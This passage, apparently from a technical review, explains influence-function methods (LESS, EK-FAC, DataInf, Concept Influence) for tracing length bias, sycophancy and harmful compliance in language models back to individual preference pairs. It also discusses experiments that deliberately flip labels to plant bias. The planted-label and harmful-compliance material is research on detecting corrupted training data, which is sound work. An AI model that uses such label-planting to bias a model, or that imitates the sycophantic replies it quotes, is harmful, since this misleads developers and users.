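Some users replace the dot product with cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths of both gradients. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which traces a model's harmful replies to individual training examples, uses the cosine at the last checkpoint. The gradient of a preference pair is its margin gradient times the error weight, so dividing by the gradient's length cancels the error weight. A training pair whose label the model gives 99% probability then gets the same weight as one whose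 label it gives 10%. This keeps well-learned pairs visible at the end of training, but it also discards information about whether the model disagrees with a label.

### LESS and its DPO version

LESS combines gradient similarity with three economies. It takes gradients only on LoRA weights, projects them to a few thousand dimensions at random, and rescales them the way the Adam optimizer would. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient ($\mu$) and squared gradient ($\nu$), and divides the first by the square root of the second. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, write the version for a single example with gradient $\gamma$ as

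$$\Gamma = \frac{\hat \mu}{\sqrt{\hat \nu} + \epsilon}, \qquad \mu = \beta_1 \mu_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta_1)\gamma, \qquad \nu = \beta_2 \nu_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta_2)\gamma^2$$

The hats mark a correction for the first steps of training, $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are decay rates unrelated to DPO's $\beta$. The result is the direction Adam would have moved the weights if the example had been the next batch.

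Dividing by $\sqrt{\nu}$ works like a rough curvature correction, because weights whose gradients are usually large take smaller steps. In the two-weight model, if the squared gradients equal the curvatures, and ignoring momentum and $\epsilon$, the pair that scored 0 under gradient similarity and 9.9 with the inverse Hessian scores 2.8. The correction moves the score in the right direction, but the square root weakens it. It also treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for two weights constraining each other, as the quality and length weights did in the four-pair example.

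Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, adapted LESS to DPO for OLMo 2, using the 378,341 pairs from its DPO training. They trained a rank-128 LoRA for four epochs on a random 5% of the pairs. They then computed each pair's DPO gradient on the LoRA weights, which takes a forward pass through both responses. They applied the Adam scaling to this gradient and projected the result to 8,192 dimensions. They repeated this at several checkpoints and averaged the scores.

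Their validation set has 150 pairs in which a harmful response is marked as chosen and a harmless one as rejected. This reverses the usual reading of the scores, so the training pairs that taught the harmful behavior score negatively in the convention used here.

The ranking took 128 hours on an H100 graphics processor, or 1.2 seconds per pair, and cost about $320. Xiao and Aranguri's own method, which compares the model's internal activations instead of gradients, took 12 hours. The projected gradients take 12 GB per checkpoint at 32-bit precision. The projection noise is about 1.1% of the product of the gradient lengths, compared with 0.4% for the higher-dimensional vectors that Min and colleagues used.

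These scores describe a LoRA model trained on 5% of the data. They apply only indirectly to the released model, which trained on all of it. One benefit is that the LoRA model never memorized the labels of the other 95% of pairs, so their error weights reflect its predictions on unseen data. It trained on the sampled 5% for four epochs, and any of those pairs that it fitted closely will score too low relative to the rest. Leaving the sampled pairs out of the ranking, or scoring them with a second LoRA model trained on a different sample, would remove the distortion.

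### Costs side by side

| Method | Curvature | Passes over the pairs | Storage | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, pairwise | Gauss–Newton in factored form, layer by layer | Two to fit, one to score | $M^2 + P^2 + MP$ numbers per layer | Links between layers and between eigenvector directions |
| DataInf | Empirical Fisher, inverted pair by pair | Two or more | One vector the size of the trained weights | Overlap between different pairs' gradients |
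| DataInf with OPORP | The same | One | 256 KB per pair | The same, and very small dot products |
| Conjugate gradients | Full Hessian or Gauss–Newton | One product per step, up to thousands, then one pass to score | A few vectors the size of the trained weights | Low-curvature directions, if it stops early |
| Gradient similarity | None | One | One vector the size of the trained weights | All curvature |
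| TracIn | None | One per checkpoint | The checkpoints | All curvature, and how one update changes later ones |
| LESS | One Adam scale per weight | One per checkpoint, after training a LoRA | 32 KB per pair and checkpoint at 8,192 dimensions | Links between weights, and everything outside the LoRA |

The best method depends partly on how many validation sets the auditor wants to use. Conjugate gradients must be rerun for each validation gradient. EK-FAC and compressed DataInf do most of their computation once, so each further validation set takes little extra compute. For a single validation set and a small LoRA, the exact calculation from the table of dot products would probably be the best choice, provided the gradients fit in storage.

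### Software

Published tools cover all of these algorithms for ordinary losses. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) report that the 2024 library dattri implements conjugate gradients, LiSSA, DataInf, EK-FAC and TracIn, among other methods, with benchmarks up to GPT-2 (124 million weights). Kronfluence implements K-FAC and EK-FAC for models up to Llama-3-8B, the size that Min and colleagues used. The code for LESS can store gradients from several checkpoints.

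Bergson, an open-source library from EleutherAI, supports K-FAC, EK-FAC and the empirical Fisher. It can restrict gradients to LoRA weights and save them to disk for reuse. It can also build a validation gradient without validation pairs. The user samples several responses to a prompt, a judge model rewards each one for showing the behavior, and Bergson computes the gradient of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning loss that weights each response by how far its reward is from the group's average.

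This is close to the DPO formula. With two responses, one rewarded 1 and the other 0, the weights are +0.5 and −0.5. Up to a constant, the gradient is then that of a preference pair whose error weight stays at 0.5. It therefore doesn't vanish just because the model already ranks the pair correctly, as the gradient of an ordinary validation pair can.

The dattri-LLM library, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues described in September 2026, includes TracIn, LESS, K-FAC and EK-FAC, among other methods, but DataInf and conjugate gradients are not listed. They report that it processed data 3.2 times as fast on average as the fastest competing library and handled a model of 110 billion weights on four graphics processors. It records gradients without changes to the existing training loop, including loops built with TRL, a widely used library for preference training. The abstract links to the source code,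 but the researchers say they will release it officially only once a venue accepts the paper.

The main experiments in both papers use ordinary text, so a developer with preference pairs needs to check how the code handles them. Training code often stacks the chosen and rejected responses as separate rows of one batch, and a tool that records gradients row by row will treat each pair as two examples. This does no harm for a dot product with a fixed $q$, because the scores of the two rows add up to the score of the pair. But the gradients of the two rows must be added before any step that squares or normalizes them, such as computing EK-FAC's eigenvalues, DataInf's denominators, Adam's second moment or a cosine. The same 100-token example can test this, because correct code computes zero curvature along a direction that raises both scores equally.

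## Experiments with planted length and sycophancy bias

Nobody knows for certain which pairs in real preference data cause a trait, so Min and colleagues changed a small share of the labels to imitate a biased labeler. They then trained a reward model on the altered data and checked whether the altered pairs received the highest influence scores.

### How the biases were planted

Each experiment used 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dataset. To plant length bias, Min and colleagues took 20% of the pairs and labelled the response with more tokens as the winner. The longer response was already the winner in most of these pairs, so they changed the labels of only 6.56% of the training set, about 984 pairs.

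Sycophancy is harder to measure than length. The pairs for this experiment came from the part of the dataset with responses from RLHF-trained models, where sycophancy is more common. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro rated each response from 1 to 5, and its sycophancy score was the average of the two ratings. A rating of 1 means the response is neutral or balanced, 3 means it has a noticeable tone of flattery, and 5 means it endorses dangerous statements or reverses its position to please the user. The rubric has no criterion for whether the user is right, so a response that agrees with a correct user could also get a high score.

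Two researchers rated 100 responses by hand to check the models' scores. The scores had a correlation of 0.56 with the human ratings, compared with 0.62 between the two researchers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.32 between the models and the researchers and 0.40 between the two researchers. The scores are about as reliable as one person's ratings, which aren't very reliable here. The researchers also tried several wordings of the prompt and kept the one whose scores best matched the human ratings. If they used the same 100 responses to choose it, 0.56 is a little too high.

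According to the paper, a label was flipped if the winner was less sycophantic than the loser by under 1.5 points. This changed 4.17% of the labels, about 626 pairs. That is surprisingly few, because the winner was less sycophantic in 16% of the held-out pairs, and small gaps are usually more common than large ones. Flipping only the large gaps would fit the count better, so the wording may be a mistake. If the wording is correct, the planted pairs differ by half a point or a point on a scale where two people often disagree by that much, and some of them aren't sycophantic at all.

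The reward model was Llama-3-8B, trained for four epochs with rank-16 LoRA. Min and colleagues scored the pairs with DataInf on compressed gradients, which gave almost the same detection results as uncompressed DataInf. The length validation set, Concise, has 2,629 held-out pairs in which the labeler chose the shorter response. The sycophancy validation set, Less Sycophantic, has 171 pairs in which the preferred response had the lower sycophancy score.

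### What the detector found

To use influence scores as a detector, we flag every pair that scores above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of planted pairs that get flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of unaltered pairs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen planted pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

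Four other detectors scored each pair. Confidence flags pairs whose label has a low probability under the reward model, and entropy flags pairs whose two responses have nearly equal probabilities of being preferred. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor detectors measure how far a pair's internal activations lie from those of the validation pairs. For these two baselines, Min and colleagues used whichever of the model's 32 layers gave the best AUC, which favors them.

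| Detector | Length: AUC | Length: average precision | Sycophancy: AUC | Sycophancy: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
| Confidence | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.533 | 0.045 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.047 |
| Guessing | 0.5 | 0.066 | 0.5 | 0.042 |

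Influence scores clearly beat the other four methods on both biases. Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro three worked examples and asked which response in each pair was more helpful and honest, counting a pair as flagged if the model disagreed with its label. At the same false positive rate, influence scores had a true positive rate 5.3% higher than GPT-4o's and 25.6% higher than Gemini's for length bias, and 14.8% and 11.9% higher for sycophancy. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples didn't help.

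Both language models date from 2024, and a 2026 model might do much better. The 5.3% lead over GPT-4o on length is so small that I don't expect a rerun to reproduce it, and the comparison is a weak argument for influence functions today.

### What an AUC of 0.8 means when 4 to 7% of labels are planted

The AUC doesn't account for how rare the planted pairs are, which affects an auditor's workload. Min and colleagues report that when the threshold is low enough to catch 80% of the planted length pairs, the detector correctly passes 66.4% of the unaltered pairs. It flags the rest, about 4,700 pairs, along with 787 planted ones. The auditor would have to read 37% of the training set, and one in seven of the flagged pairs would be planted.

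For sycophancy, the detector leaves only 48.9% of the unaltered pairs unflagged at the same setting. It flags about 7,800 pairs, more than half of the training set, and 500 of these are planted. About one in 16 flagged pairs is therefore planted, compared with one in 24 among pairs picked at random.

The rankings are better near the top. Average precision takes each planted pair, computes the share of planted pairs among everything ranked at least as high, and averages these shares. It is 0.237 for length, or about one in four, compared with one in 15 for a random order. For sycophancy it is about one in eight. Three of the four pairs with the most harmful length scores were planted, and the preferred response in the fourth was also long. Only one of the top four for sycophancy was planted. In another of those four, a user thanks the assistant for analyzing a story, and a reply offering support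 with romantic relationships is preferred to "You're welcome!"

These figures support reading the top few hundred pairs but not deleting every pair above a threshold that catches most of the bias, because nearly all of the deleted pairs would have their original labels.

### A detector that only compares lengths

Min and colleagues don't report the simplest baseline for length bias, flagging every pair whose winner is longer. By construction, this rule catches every planted pair, and its false positive rate is the share of unaltered pairs with a longer winner. That share can be estimated from the held-out data, where the longer response won 57% of the time. If the training pairs are similar, the rule flags 61% of the unaltered pairs, and its AUC is about 0.70. The number of flipped labels implies more long winners in the training data, which would lower the AUC to about 0.64. Either way,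 the rule beats the other four baselines in the table without needing a reward model.

Influence scores add information beyond length. Because 61% of the unaltered pairs have long winners, the AUC of 0.80 is a weighted average of the AUC for planted pairs against unaltered short winners (39%) and the AUC for planted pairs against unaltered long winners (61%). Even if the first were perfect, the second would have to be at least 0.67 to give 0.80. The scores therefore partly distinguish planted long winners from ordinary ones, which length alone can't do. The error weight is probably the reason, since a person rejected the long response in every planted pair, often with good cause, and the model gives the planted labels lower probability.

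A similar rule for sycophancy would flag each pair whose winner has the higher sycophancy score. It would catch every planted pair, but this is circular because the same scores determined which labels to flip. If the training pairs resemble the held-out ones, where the winner was more sycophantic 14% of the time, nearly one in four flagged pairs would be planted. A developer who trusts a language model to score sycophancy can therefore score the training pairs directly. Influence functions make more sense if scoring is expensive, since they need scores only for the validation pairs, or if the developer wants to know which pairs affected the model and not just which ones look sycophantic.

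### The validation set is part of the method

Min and colleagues repeated the length experiment with the Verbose set, the 3,492 held-out pairs in which the longer response won. The AUC fell to 0.202, far worse than guessing. Reversing the ranking would give 0.798, almost exactly the result with the Concise set, so the ranking is about as informative with either set.

The sign of the planted pairs' scores depends almost entirely on whether the validation winners are short or long. If the scores mostly tracked quality, the planted pairs would look harmful against both validation sets, because the winners in each are the responses that people preferred. Min and colleagues conclude that the scores may reflect verbosity more than quality.

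The full validation set, which combines Concise and Verbose, did worse than Concise but still detected planted pairs. Pooling the two cancels much of the length signal, so the remaining signal probably comes from something else the winners share, such as quality. For sycophancy, the full set and a set of 150 pairs with more sycophantic winners also did worse than Less Sycophantic.

The validation set can be small, but it has to resemble the training data. In random subsets, the average AUC stopped improving at around 50 pairs for length bias and 100 for sycophancy bias. Min and colleagues built another concise set from HelpSteer2, a dataset of prompts that real users had sent to ChatGPT and responses from a newer model. It had 145 pairs in which the shorter response had the higher helpfulness score. Although this set was larger than 50 pairs, the AUC for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.620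 with it, about the same as the 0.616 of the confidence detector, which needs no validation set.

Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary influence functions, when applied to DPO, implicitly treat the validation labels as correct, even if they are biased.

Xiao and Aranguri show how to build a validation set for a behavior that, unlike length, has no simple measure. After DPO, the OLMo 2 model sometimes complied with harmful requests that ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. They generated 8,000 harmful prompts and sampled 100 responses to each, with and without such an instruction, from the model before and after DPO. They kept the 150 prompts that drew a toxic response only from the later model and only with the instruction. The harmless response in each validation pair came from the earlier model. The method needs both checkpoints, but its pairs isolate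 the behavior much better than pairs in which the shorter response won isolate length bias.

### Replacing the validation loss with a direction

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this dependence on particular examples. They argue that influence scores for a single test example favor training examples with similar wording, even when the developer cares about a broad trait such as sycophancy. They instead represent the trait as a direction $v$ in the model's activations, the numbers a layer computes while reading text. This direction can come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, or from a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable parts.

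The quantity of interest is now how strongly the trait is active in a piece of text $x$:

$$f_v(x) = v^{\top} a(x), \qquad \mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\,\nabla f_v(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the layer's activation. A positive score means that giving the example more weight makes the trait more active. The paper omits the minus sign. The method doesn't need a validation loss, but it does need some text $x$ on which to measure the direction. Kowal and colleagues use the fine-tuned model's responses that show the trait most strongly.

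Concept Influence also has faster approximations. Replacing the Hessian and a second matrix with the identity leaves the dot product of $v$ with the loss gradient at that layer. Approximating that gradient by a difference in activations gives the projection difference, $v^{\top}[a(y) - a(y')]$, where $y$ is the training response and $y'$ is what the model would have written itself. Dropping $a(y')$ gives the vector filter, $v^{\top}a(y)$. On 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, the projection difference 142 and the vector filter 57.

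Kowal and colleagues tested all this on supervised fine-tuning with the next-token loss, not on a Bradley–Terry or DPO loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets in which half of the examples were bad, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. They then removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained, and had a language model rate how "evil" or sycophantic the retrained model was. For sycophancy in Qwen, both Concept Influence and the projection difference beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The vector filter sometimes failed completely when the training data had little to do with the trait, as with wrong answers to math problems. Finding bad examples that make up half of the data is also much easier than finding 4% of the labels.

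The method could be adapted to preference pairs. A DPO pair's gradient is the difference between the two responses' next-token gradients, scaled by the error weight $e$ and by $\beta$. Applying the projection difference to each response and subtracting gives

$$e\,\beta\, v^{\top}\big[a(y_w) - a(y_l)\big]$$

If the approximation has the same scale for both responses, the model's own response $y'$ cancels and there is no need to generate one. That condition is doubtful when the responses differ a lot in length. The resulting score is the one Xiao and Aranguri use in their activation-based method, apart from the error weight and a normalization. The error weight would be worth keeping in a search for planted labels.

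A direction offers little for length, because the token count is already exact, but it might help with sycophancy, since a direction built from many examples could be less sensitive to the quirks of 171 pairs. Nobody appears to have tried this on planted preference labels.

### How planted bias differs from real bias

Experimenters who plant labels know which ones they changed, so they can count both misses and false alarms. In an ordinary audit, readers can judge the pairs at the top of a list but can't tell how many bad ones are further down.

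However, the HH labels had errors before Min and colleagues changed any, so a label that was already length-biased counts as a false alarm if it scores high. *PLC-DPO* (2026) gives an idea of how common label errors are in another dataset, UltraFeedback, where an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 unaltered pairs. Reward models make mistakes too, so this isn't an error rate, but it suggests that the precision figures above are somewhat too low.

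The planted test is probably too easy in another way. In every planted length pair, a person looked at both responses and preferred the shorter one. A real labeler with a length bias chooses the long response because it seems better, as in the Everest pair, and that response may be quite persuasive. The reward model may then give the label a high probability, which makes the error weight and the score small.

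Real sycophancy is also less uniform than planted sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes pressure to agree with the user as localized, with its size and even its direction depending on whether the user's claim is valid, how open the user is to correction, the subject and the annotation protocol. A rule that flips labels by a score gap does not account for these factors. Some sycophancy may not come from the preference stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how strongly training examples align with a sycophancy direction and found that preference data were not consistently more sycophantic than the earlier supervised fine-tuning data. Influence scores for preference pairs can't trace sycophancy that the model learned before preference training.

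A reward model can also become length-biased without length-biased labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH pairs after swapping labels at random. The correlation between reward and response length was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half the labels swapped, at which point the labels carry no information about preference. (The two figures use different correlation coefficients, so the comparison is rough.) A model trained on random labels apparently relies on length. Ranking the pairs in such data by their influence on the length bias would still put some at the top, but those pairs would be no more responsible for the bias than the rest.

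The experiments by Min and colleagues also cover only one dataset family, one base model and two biases. Most importantly, the researchers built the validation sets to oppose the biases they had planted. This is a fair test for a developer who already suspects length bias, but it gives no evidence that influence functions can find a bias nobody has thought to look for.

### Other tests with planted labels

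No published study appears to have repeated these experiments on another dataset or model, or to have used influence scores to search for length or sycophancy bias planted in DPO data. The closest evidence comes from experiments with other kinds of planted error.

Influence functions do much better on simple image labels. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) flipped labels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and one threshold caught almost 90% of the flipped labels while flagging 0.40% of the others. Flipped labels were harder to separate from the others on chest X-rays. Some of the difficulty with preference pairs probably comes from the data rather than the formula, because two people can reasonably disagree about which of two helpful answers is better, while a digit usually has one correct label.

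Some detectors for DPO use neither influence scores nor a validation set. *PLC-DPO* flipped 20% of the labels and estimated during training how likely each label was to have been flipped. The estimate averaged 0.473 on flipped pairs and 0.197 on the others, with an AUC of 0.731. That AUC is close to the 0.711 for sycophancy in Min and colleagues' experiment, but the flips, data and loss differ, so the two numbers don't show which method is better.

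*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to comparisons that the model contradicts and leaves the other weights unchanged. When 10–30% of labels were flipped, its corrections were concentrated on those labels. The paper also proves, for a simplified model with a linear margin, that flips can be recovered once their margins are on the order of $\log n$ for $n$ comparisons. The same limit applies to any method with one label per comparison.

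The limit follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. An honest labeler picks the lower-reward response with probability about $e^{-m}$ when the reward margin $m$ is large, so among $n$ honest comparisons with that margin, about $ne^{-m}$ are reversed by chance. This number falls below one only when $m$ exceeds $\log n$, which is 9.6 for 15,000 pairs. A flipped label on a closer comparison looks the same as one of these chance reversals. Planted length bias gives additional evidence because all of the flips favor the longer response, and the Concise set lets influence scores use this pattern.

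## Audits of real comparisons and attempts to trace bias to labelers

In preference data that nobody has altered, there is no list of bad labels to check an influence ranking against. Someone can read the pairs at the top of the ranking, or compare the scores with what the model went on to do. Min and colleagues did the first and Li and colleagues the second. (Xiao and Aranguri also audited real comparisons, from OLMo 2, but their evidence comes from retraining.)

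### Rereading the most harmful pairs

Min and colleagues retrained their reward model on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH data, this time with the original labels. They scored the pairs against the Concise set, in which the shorter response always won, and took the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores. For comparison, they drew another 100 at random.

Four annotators, including two of the paper's authors, read each conversation and picked the more helpful and honest response, or called a tie. They didn't know which response the original labeler had chosen. A pair counted as mislabeled if they preferred the response the labeler had rejected. Min and colleagues then repeated the survey for sycophancy, using scores against the Less Sycophantic set and pairs from the part of the dataset with responses from RLHF-trained models.

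| Sample of 100 pairs | Mislabeled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful against the Concise set | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random, length experiment | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Most harmful against the Less Sycophantic set | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random, sycophancy experiment | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain either gap in the share of mislabeled pairs, which is 34 percentage points for length (95% confidence interval roughly 22 to 46) and 22 points for sycophancy (roughly 9 to 35). The length ranking found mislabeled pairs at 3.6 times the random rate, but the sycophancy ranking found them at only 1.7 times that rate.

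The random rate for sycophancy is surprisingly high. Either a third of the labels in that part of the dataset are wrong, or careful readers often disagree with the original labelers about which response is more helpful. Min and colleagues acknowledge that such judgments vary from person to person, but they don't report how often their four annotators agreed, which would help distinguish the two explanations. They also don't say whether the annotators could tell which pairs came from the top of the ranking. Two authors who knew the hypothesis might have guessed this when they saw a long, rambling answer beside a short one.

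The survey measures how many pairs near the top are mislabeled, but not how many mislabeled pairs the ranking misses. If 13% of all 15,000 labels in the length experiment are wrong, there are about 1,950 bad labels, and the top 100 contains 47 of them. Reversing the top 100 labels automatically would not help much, because it would correct 47 and spoil 38. A developer would do better to have people reread the pairs, as Min and colleagues did.

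### Length bias or plain error

The examples Min and colleagues print from the top of the length ranking resemble the Everest pair. When a user asks how long it takes to become a US citizen, the winning response runs to several paragraphs and confuses citizenship with applying for a green card, while the losing one gives the residence requirement and a processing time in two sentences. When another user is locked out of a car, the winning response recommends an app for getting a jump-start, which wouldn't open the door, and the losing one suggests the manufacturer's roadside assistance number. In a third pair, about how scientists know what dinosaurs looked like, the winning response mostly repeats that some were big and some small, and describes velociraptors as both.

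These answers are long, but they are also wrong or beside the point, and the annotators judged only which response was better. A labeler who chose the citizenship answer may have liked its length or may have known nothing about immigration law, and the comparison would be called "mislabeled" in either case.

The ranking itself would produce this result even if no labeler were biased toward length. Suppose labelers err on 13% of pairs and half of their errors favor the longer response, so that the longer response wins wrongly in about 975 pairs. Each of these pairs pushes the reward model toward length, and the model probably gives many of their labels low probability, so they would tend to rank among the most harmful pairs for the Concise set. The 975 errors in favor of shorter responses would mostly get helpful scores, so an auditor reading the top of the ranking would not see them. The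 auditor would find a list full of long, wrong winners and might conclude that the labelers were biased, though they had erred equally in both directions.

Labelers are biased toward longer responses if they choose wrongly more often when the shorter response is better than when the longer one is. Testing for this would require a random sample of several hundred reread pairs, since 13 errors are too few to split between these two cases. Rereading two more lists would show what the validation set contributes: the 100 pairs to whose labels the model gives the lowest probability, and the 100 most harmful pairs against the Verbose set, where the longer response won. If readers judged about half of the pairs in these lists mislabeled too, the score would be detecting errors in general, and the Concise set would mostly determine the direction of the errors found.

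Why a labeler wrongly chose the longer response matters less to a developer who only wants a less wordy model, because the comparison trains the model toward longer responses either way. The reason still affects the remedy, because instructions to ignore length would help labelers who are biased toward it but not labelers who don't know the answer.

The sycophancy examples are milder. After a user corrects the assistant about who governs Myanmar, the winning response apologizes at length, condemns the coup and describes itself as a human rights organization. The losing response apologizes more briefly and claims to have updated its databases. In another pair, a user says that "God bless" is a good sentiment, and the winner says it personally agrees and wishes the user continued blessings. In the third, a user confirms that the assistant was right about which of two banks is older, and the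 winner thanks the user effusively for checking. The user was right about Myanmar's ruler and, according to the conversation, about the banks. These pairs therefore reward flattery and an overly personal tone, but none rewards agreeing with a false claim, the more dangerous kind of sycophancy.

### Scores for three stages of training

Li and colleagues (2024) used influence scores to explain changes they had already measured. They trained three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights, and Llama-7B on about 100,000 HH pairs. They first gave each model supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, then trained one copy with DPO and another with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO, which is used in much of RLHF, samples responses from the policy and makes those with higher rewards more likely.

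Afterwards the models recognized immoral actions better, but they answered fewer questions truthfully and revealed more private information. The largest change was in stereotyping. Li and colleagues asked each model whether it agreed with 1,152 biased statements about groups of people, and the rate of agreement rose from below 40% to above 80%, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. They suggest the models became sycophantic, since comparisons for helpfulness may teach a model to agree with whatever the user asserts.

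They scored the pairs with DataInf, using each stage's own loss. Each validation pair consists of the model's outputs to the same benchmark prompt before and after the training stage, which is a neat way to build a validation set for a behavior that nobody has labeled. However, the paper describes the earlier output as the chosen response. With the minus sign in the contribution score below, this would give positive scores to training pairs that pull the model back toward its old behavior. Li and colleagues interpret positive scores the opposite way, which requires the later output to be the chosen response.

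The contribution score of a whole stage is

$$K = -\frac{\mathcal I(z_1) + \dots + \mathcal I(z_n)}{n\,M}, \qquad M = \text{the largest } |\mathcal I(z)| \text{ of any pair}$$

The contribution is the average of the pairs' influences, each divided by the largest absolute influence, with the sign reversed, so it lies between −1 and 1. The division makes contributions hard to compare across stages or models. For example, if 1,000 pairs each have an influence of −1, the contribution is 1. Adding a single pair with an influence of −100 increases the total effect by 10% but lowers the contribution to 0.011. Li and colleagues recognize that a small value usually means a few pairs dominate.

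At a minimum of the training loss, the average score would be zero for every behavior, whatever the data had taught the model. The gradients of all the pairs add up to zero there, and each score is a fixed vector times the pair's gradient, so the scores add up to zero too. The average differs from zero here because training stopped early, and because Li and colleagues replaced each model's weight changes with a rank-4 LoRA approximation before computing gradients. So it mainly measures whether a further training step on the same data would push the model toward the chosen outputs in the validation pairs.

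This weakens Li and colleagues' evidence for their method. They write that high contribution scores align with the observed benchmark changes, which "cross-validates" the attribution. But the validation pairs already contain the observed change, and a model that is moving in some direction when training stops would usually keep moving that way for a while if training continued. The average score could therefore agree with the trend even if the scores of individual pairs were inaccurate.

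One of the few scores they report as numbers doesn't follow the trend. They found that supervised fine-tuning contributed most to the loss of truthfulness, yet its contribution score for truthfulness in Pythia-6.9B is only 0.021. They use this case as an example of a concentrated distribution of scores, which may well be right. But if a high score confirms the method and a low score is taken to mean that a few pairs had most of the influence, the comparison can hardly produce evidence against the method.

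Li and colleagues also chose pairs from the dataset that looked likely to harm each trait, then looked up their scores, which "mostly match human intuition". Min and colleagues' survey is stronger evidence because they used the scores to choose the pairs and the readers had a random sample for comparison.

Scoring each stage separately is useful because the same pair can have opposite effects at different stages. In Li and colleagues' data, an automatic detector rated 5.7% of the chosen responses as highly toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the chosen response, so a mildly toxic one trains the model toward toxicity. In DPO, the same pair trains the model away from toxicity if the rejected response is more toxic. An audit that scores only the DPO stage would count such a pair as purely helpful.

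### From the reward model to the policy

For PPO, Li and colleagues scored preference pairs only by their effect on the reward model, because the pairs never enter the policy's loss. They argue that this is appropriate because PPO changes the policy by maximizing the reward. This is a reasonable start, but a pair can change the reward model without changing the policy much.

The exact solution of the RLHF objective, from which DPO also starts, shows what is missing. A little extra weight on pair $z$ changes the reward of response $y$ at the rate

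$$\delta r(x,y) = -\nabla r_\theta(x,y)^{\top} H^{-1}\nabla \ell_{\text{BT}}(z)$$

If the policy is the ideal one for that reward, the average of any measurable trait $b(y)$, such as length, changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,b\,] = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}_{\pi^*}\big(b,\ \delta r\big)$$

The covariance is large when the responses that gain reward also have more of the trait. It is computed over the responses that the policy generates, whereas the reward model's influence score is computed only on the validation pairs.

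Suppose a policy writes either 100 or 300 tokens, with equal probability, and one group of pairs raises the reward of the long version by 0.02. With $\beta = 0.1$, the average response grows by about 10 tokens. If the policy already writes the long version 99% of the time, the average grows by only about 0.4 tokens, even though the pairs have the same influence on the reward model.

Real PPO runs also stop well short of the ideal policy, and the outcome depends on their learning rate, how long they train and which responses they happen to sample. Recent work on attribution for PPO addresses this part of the process by scoring rollouts (the responses or actions the policy produces during training) together with their rewards.

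*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) scores the rollouts of one training round by the dot product of their gradients with the gradient of a target, a method related to TracIn. Its language-model experiment trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to continue text without toxicity. The reward came from an existing toxicity detector, so there were no preference comparisons to trace.

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applies a similar score to reasoning problems. In each round, the method computes the gradient of the next-token loss on good worked solutions, drops every rollout whose gradient points the other way, and weights the rest in proportion to their scores. The filtered version of PPO significantly outperformed its baselines in 36 of 45 comparisons. Rollouts that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning were more common among those with negative scores,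 so a gradient score can detect a flaw that a reward based only on the outcome misses.

A score for one round leaves out a rollout's later effects. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) track how removing a rollout affects the remaining rounds, through both the weights from which later updates start and the policy that generates later rollouts. In a simulated landing task, they found samples that looked harmful within a few rounds but helped in the long run.

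Liu and colleagues tested their estimates by removing subsets of the training data, retraining over two rounds and computing the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. On two simulated walking robots the correlations were weak, at 0.19 and 0.22, though higher than TracIn's 0.06 and 0.14. Leaving out the second path, through later sampling, reduced the computation and changed the correlations by 0.001 or less.

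All three papers take the reward as given, so none traces a policy's behaviour back to a preference pair. Doing so would require working out the change $\delta r$ that the pair makes to each rollout's reward, how that changes how strongly PPO reinforces the rollout, and how these effects accumulate over all the rounds. DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs, so it avoids these steps and is, for now, the easier setting for an audit.

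### Adding up scores by labeler

So far the unit has been the pair. A developer who suspects that one labeler rewards flattery would like a score for that person. The influence formula is linear in the training gradient, so the score for a labeler $a$ with a set of pairs $S_a$ is simply a sum:

$$\mathcal{I}(S_a) = \sum_{z \in S_a} \mathcal{I}(z)$$

Dropping all of labeler $a$'s pairs, $S_a$, is predicted to change the validation loss by $-\mathcal{I}(S_a)/n$, where $\mathcal{I}(S_a)$ is the sum of the pairs' individual influence scores. Once those scores exist, the sum takes almost no compute.

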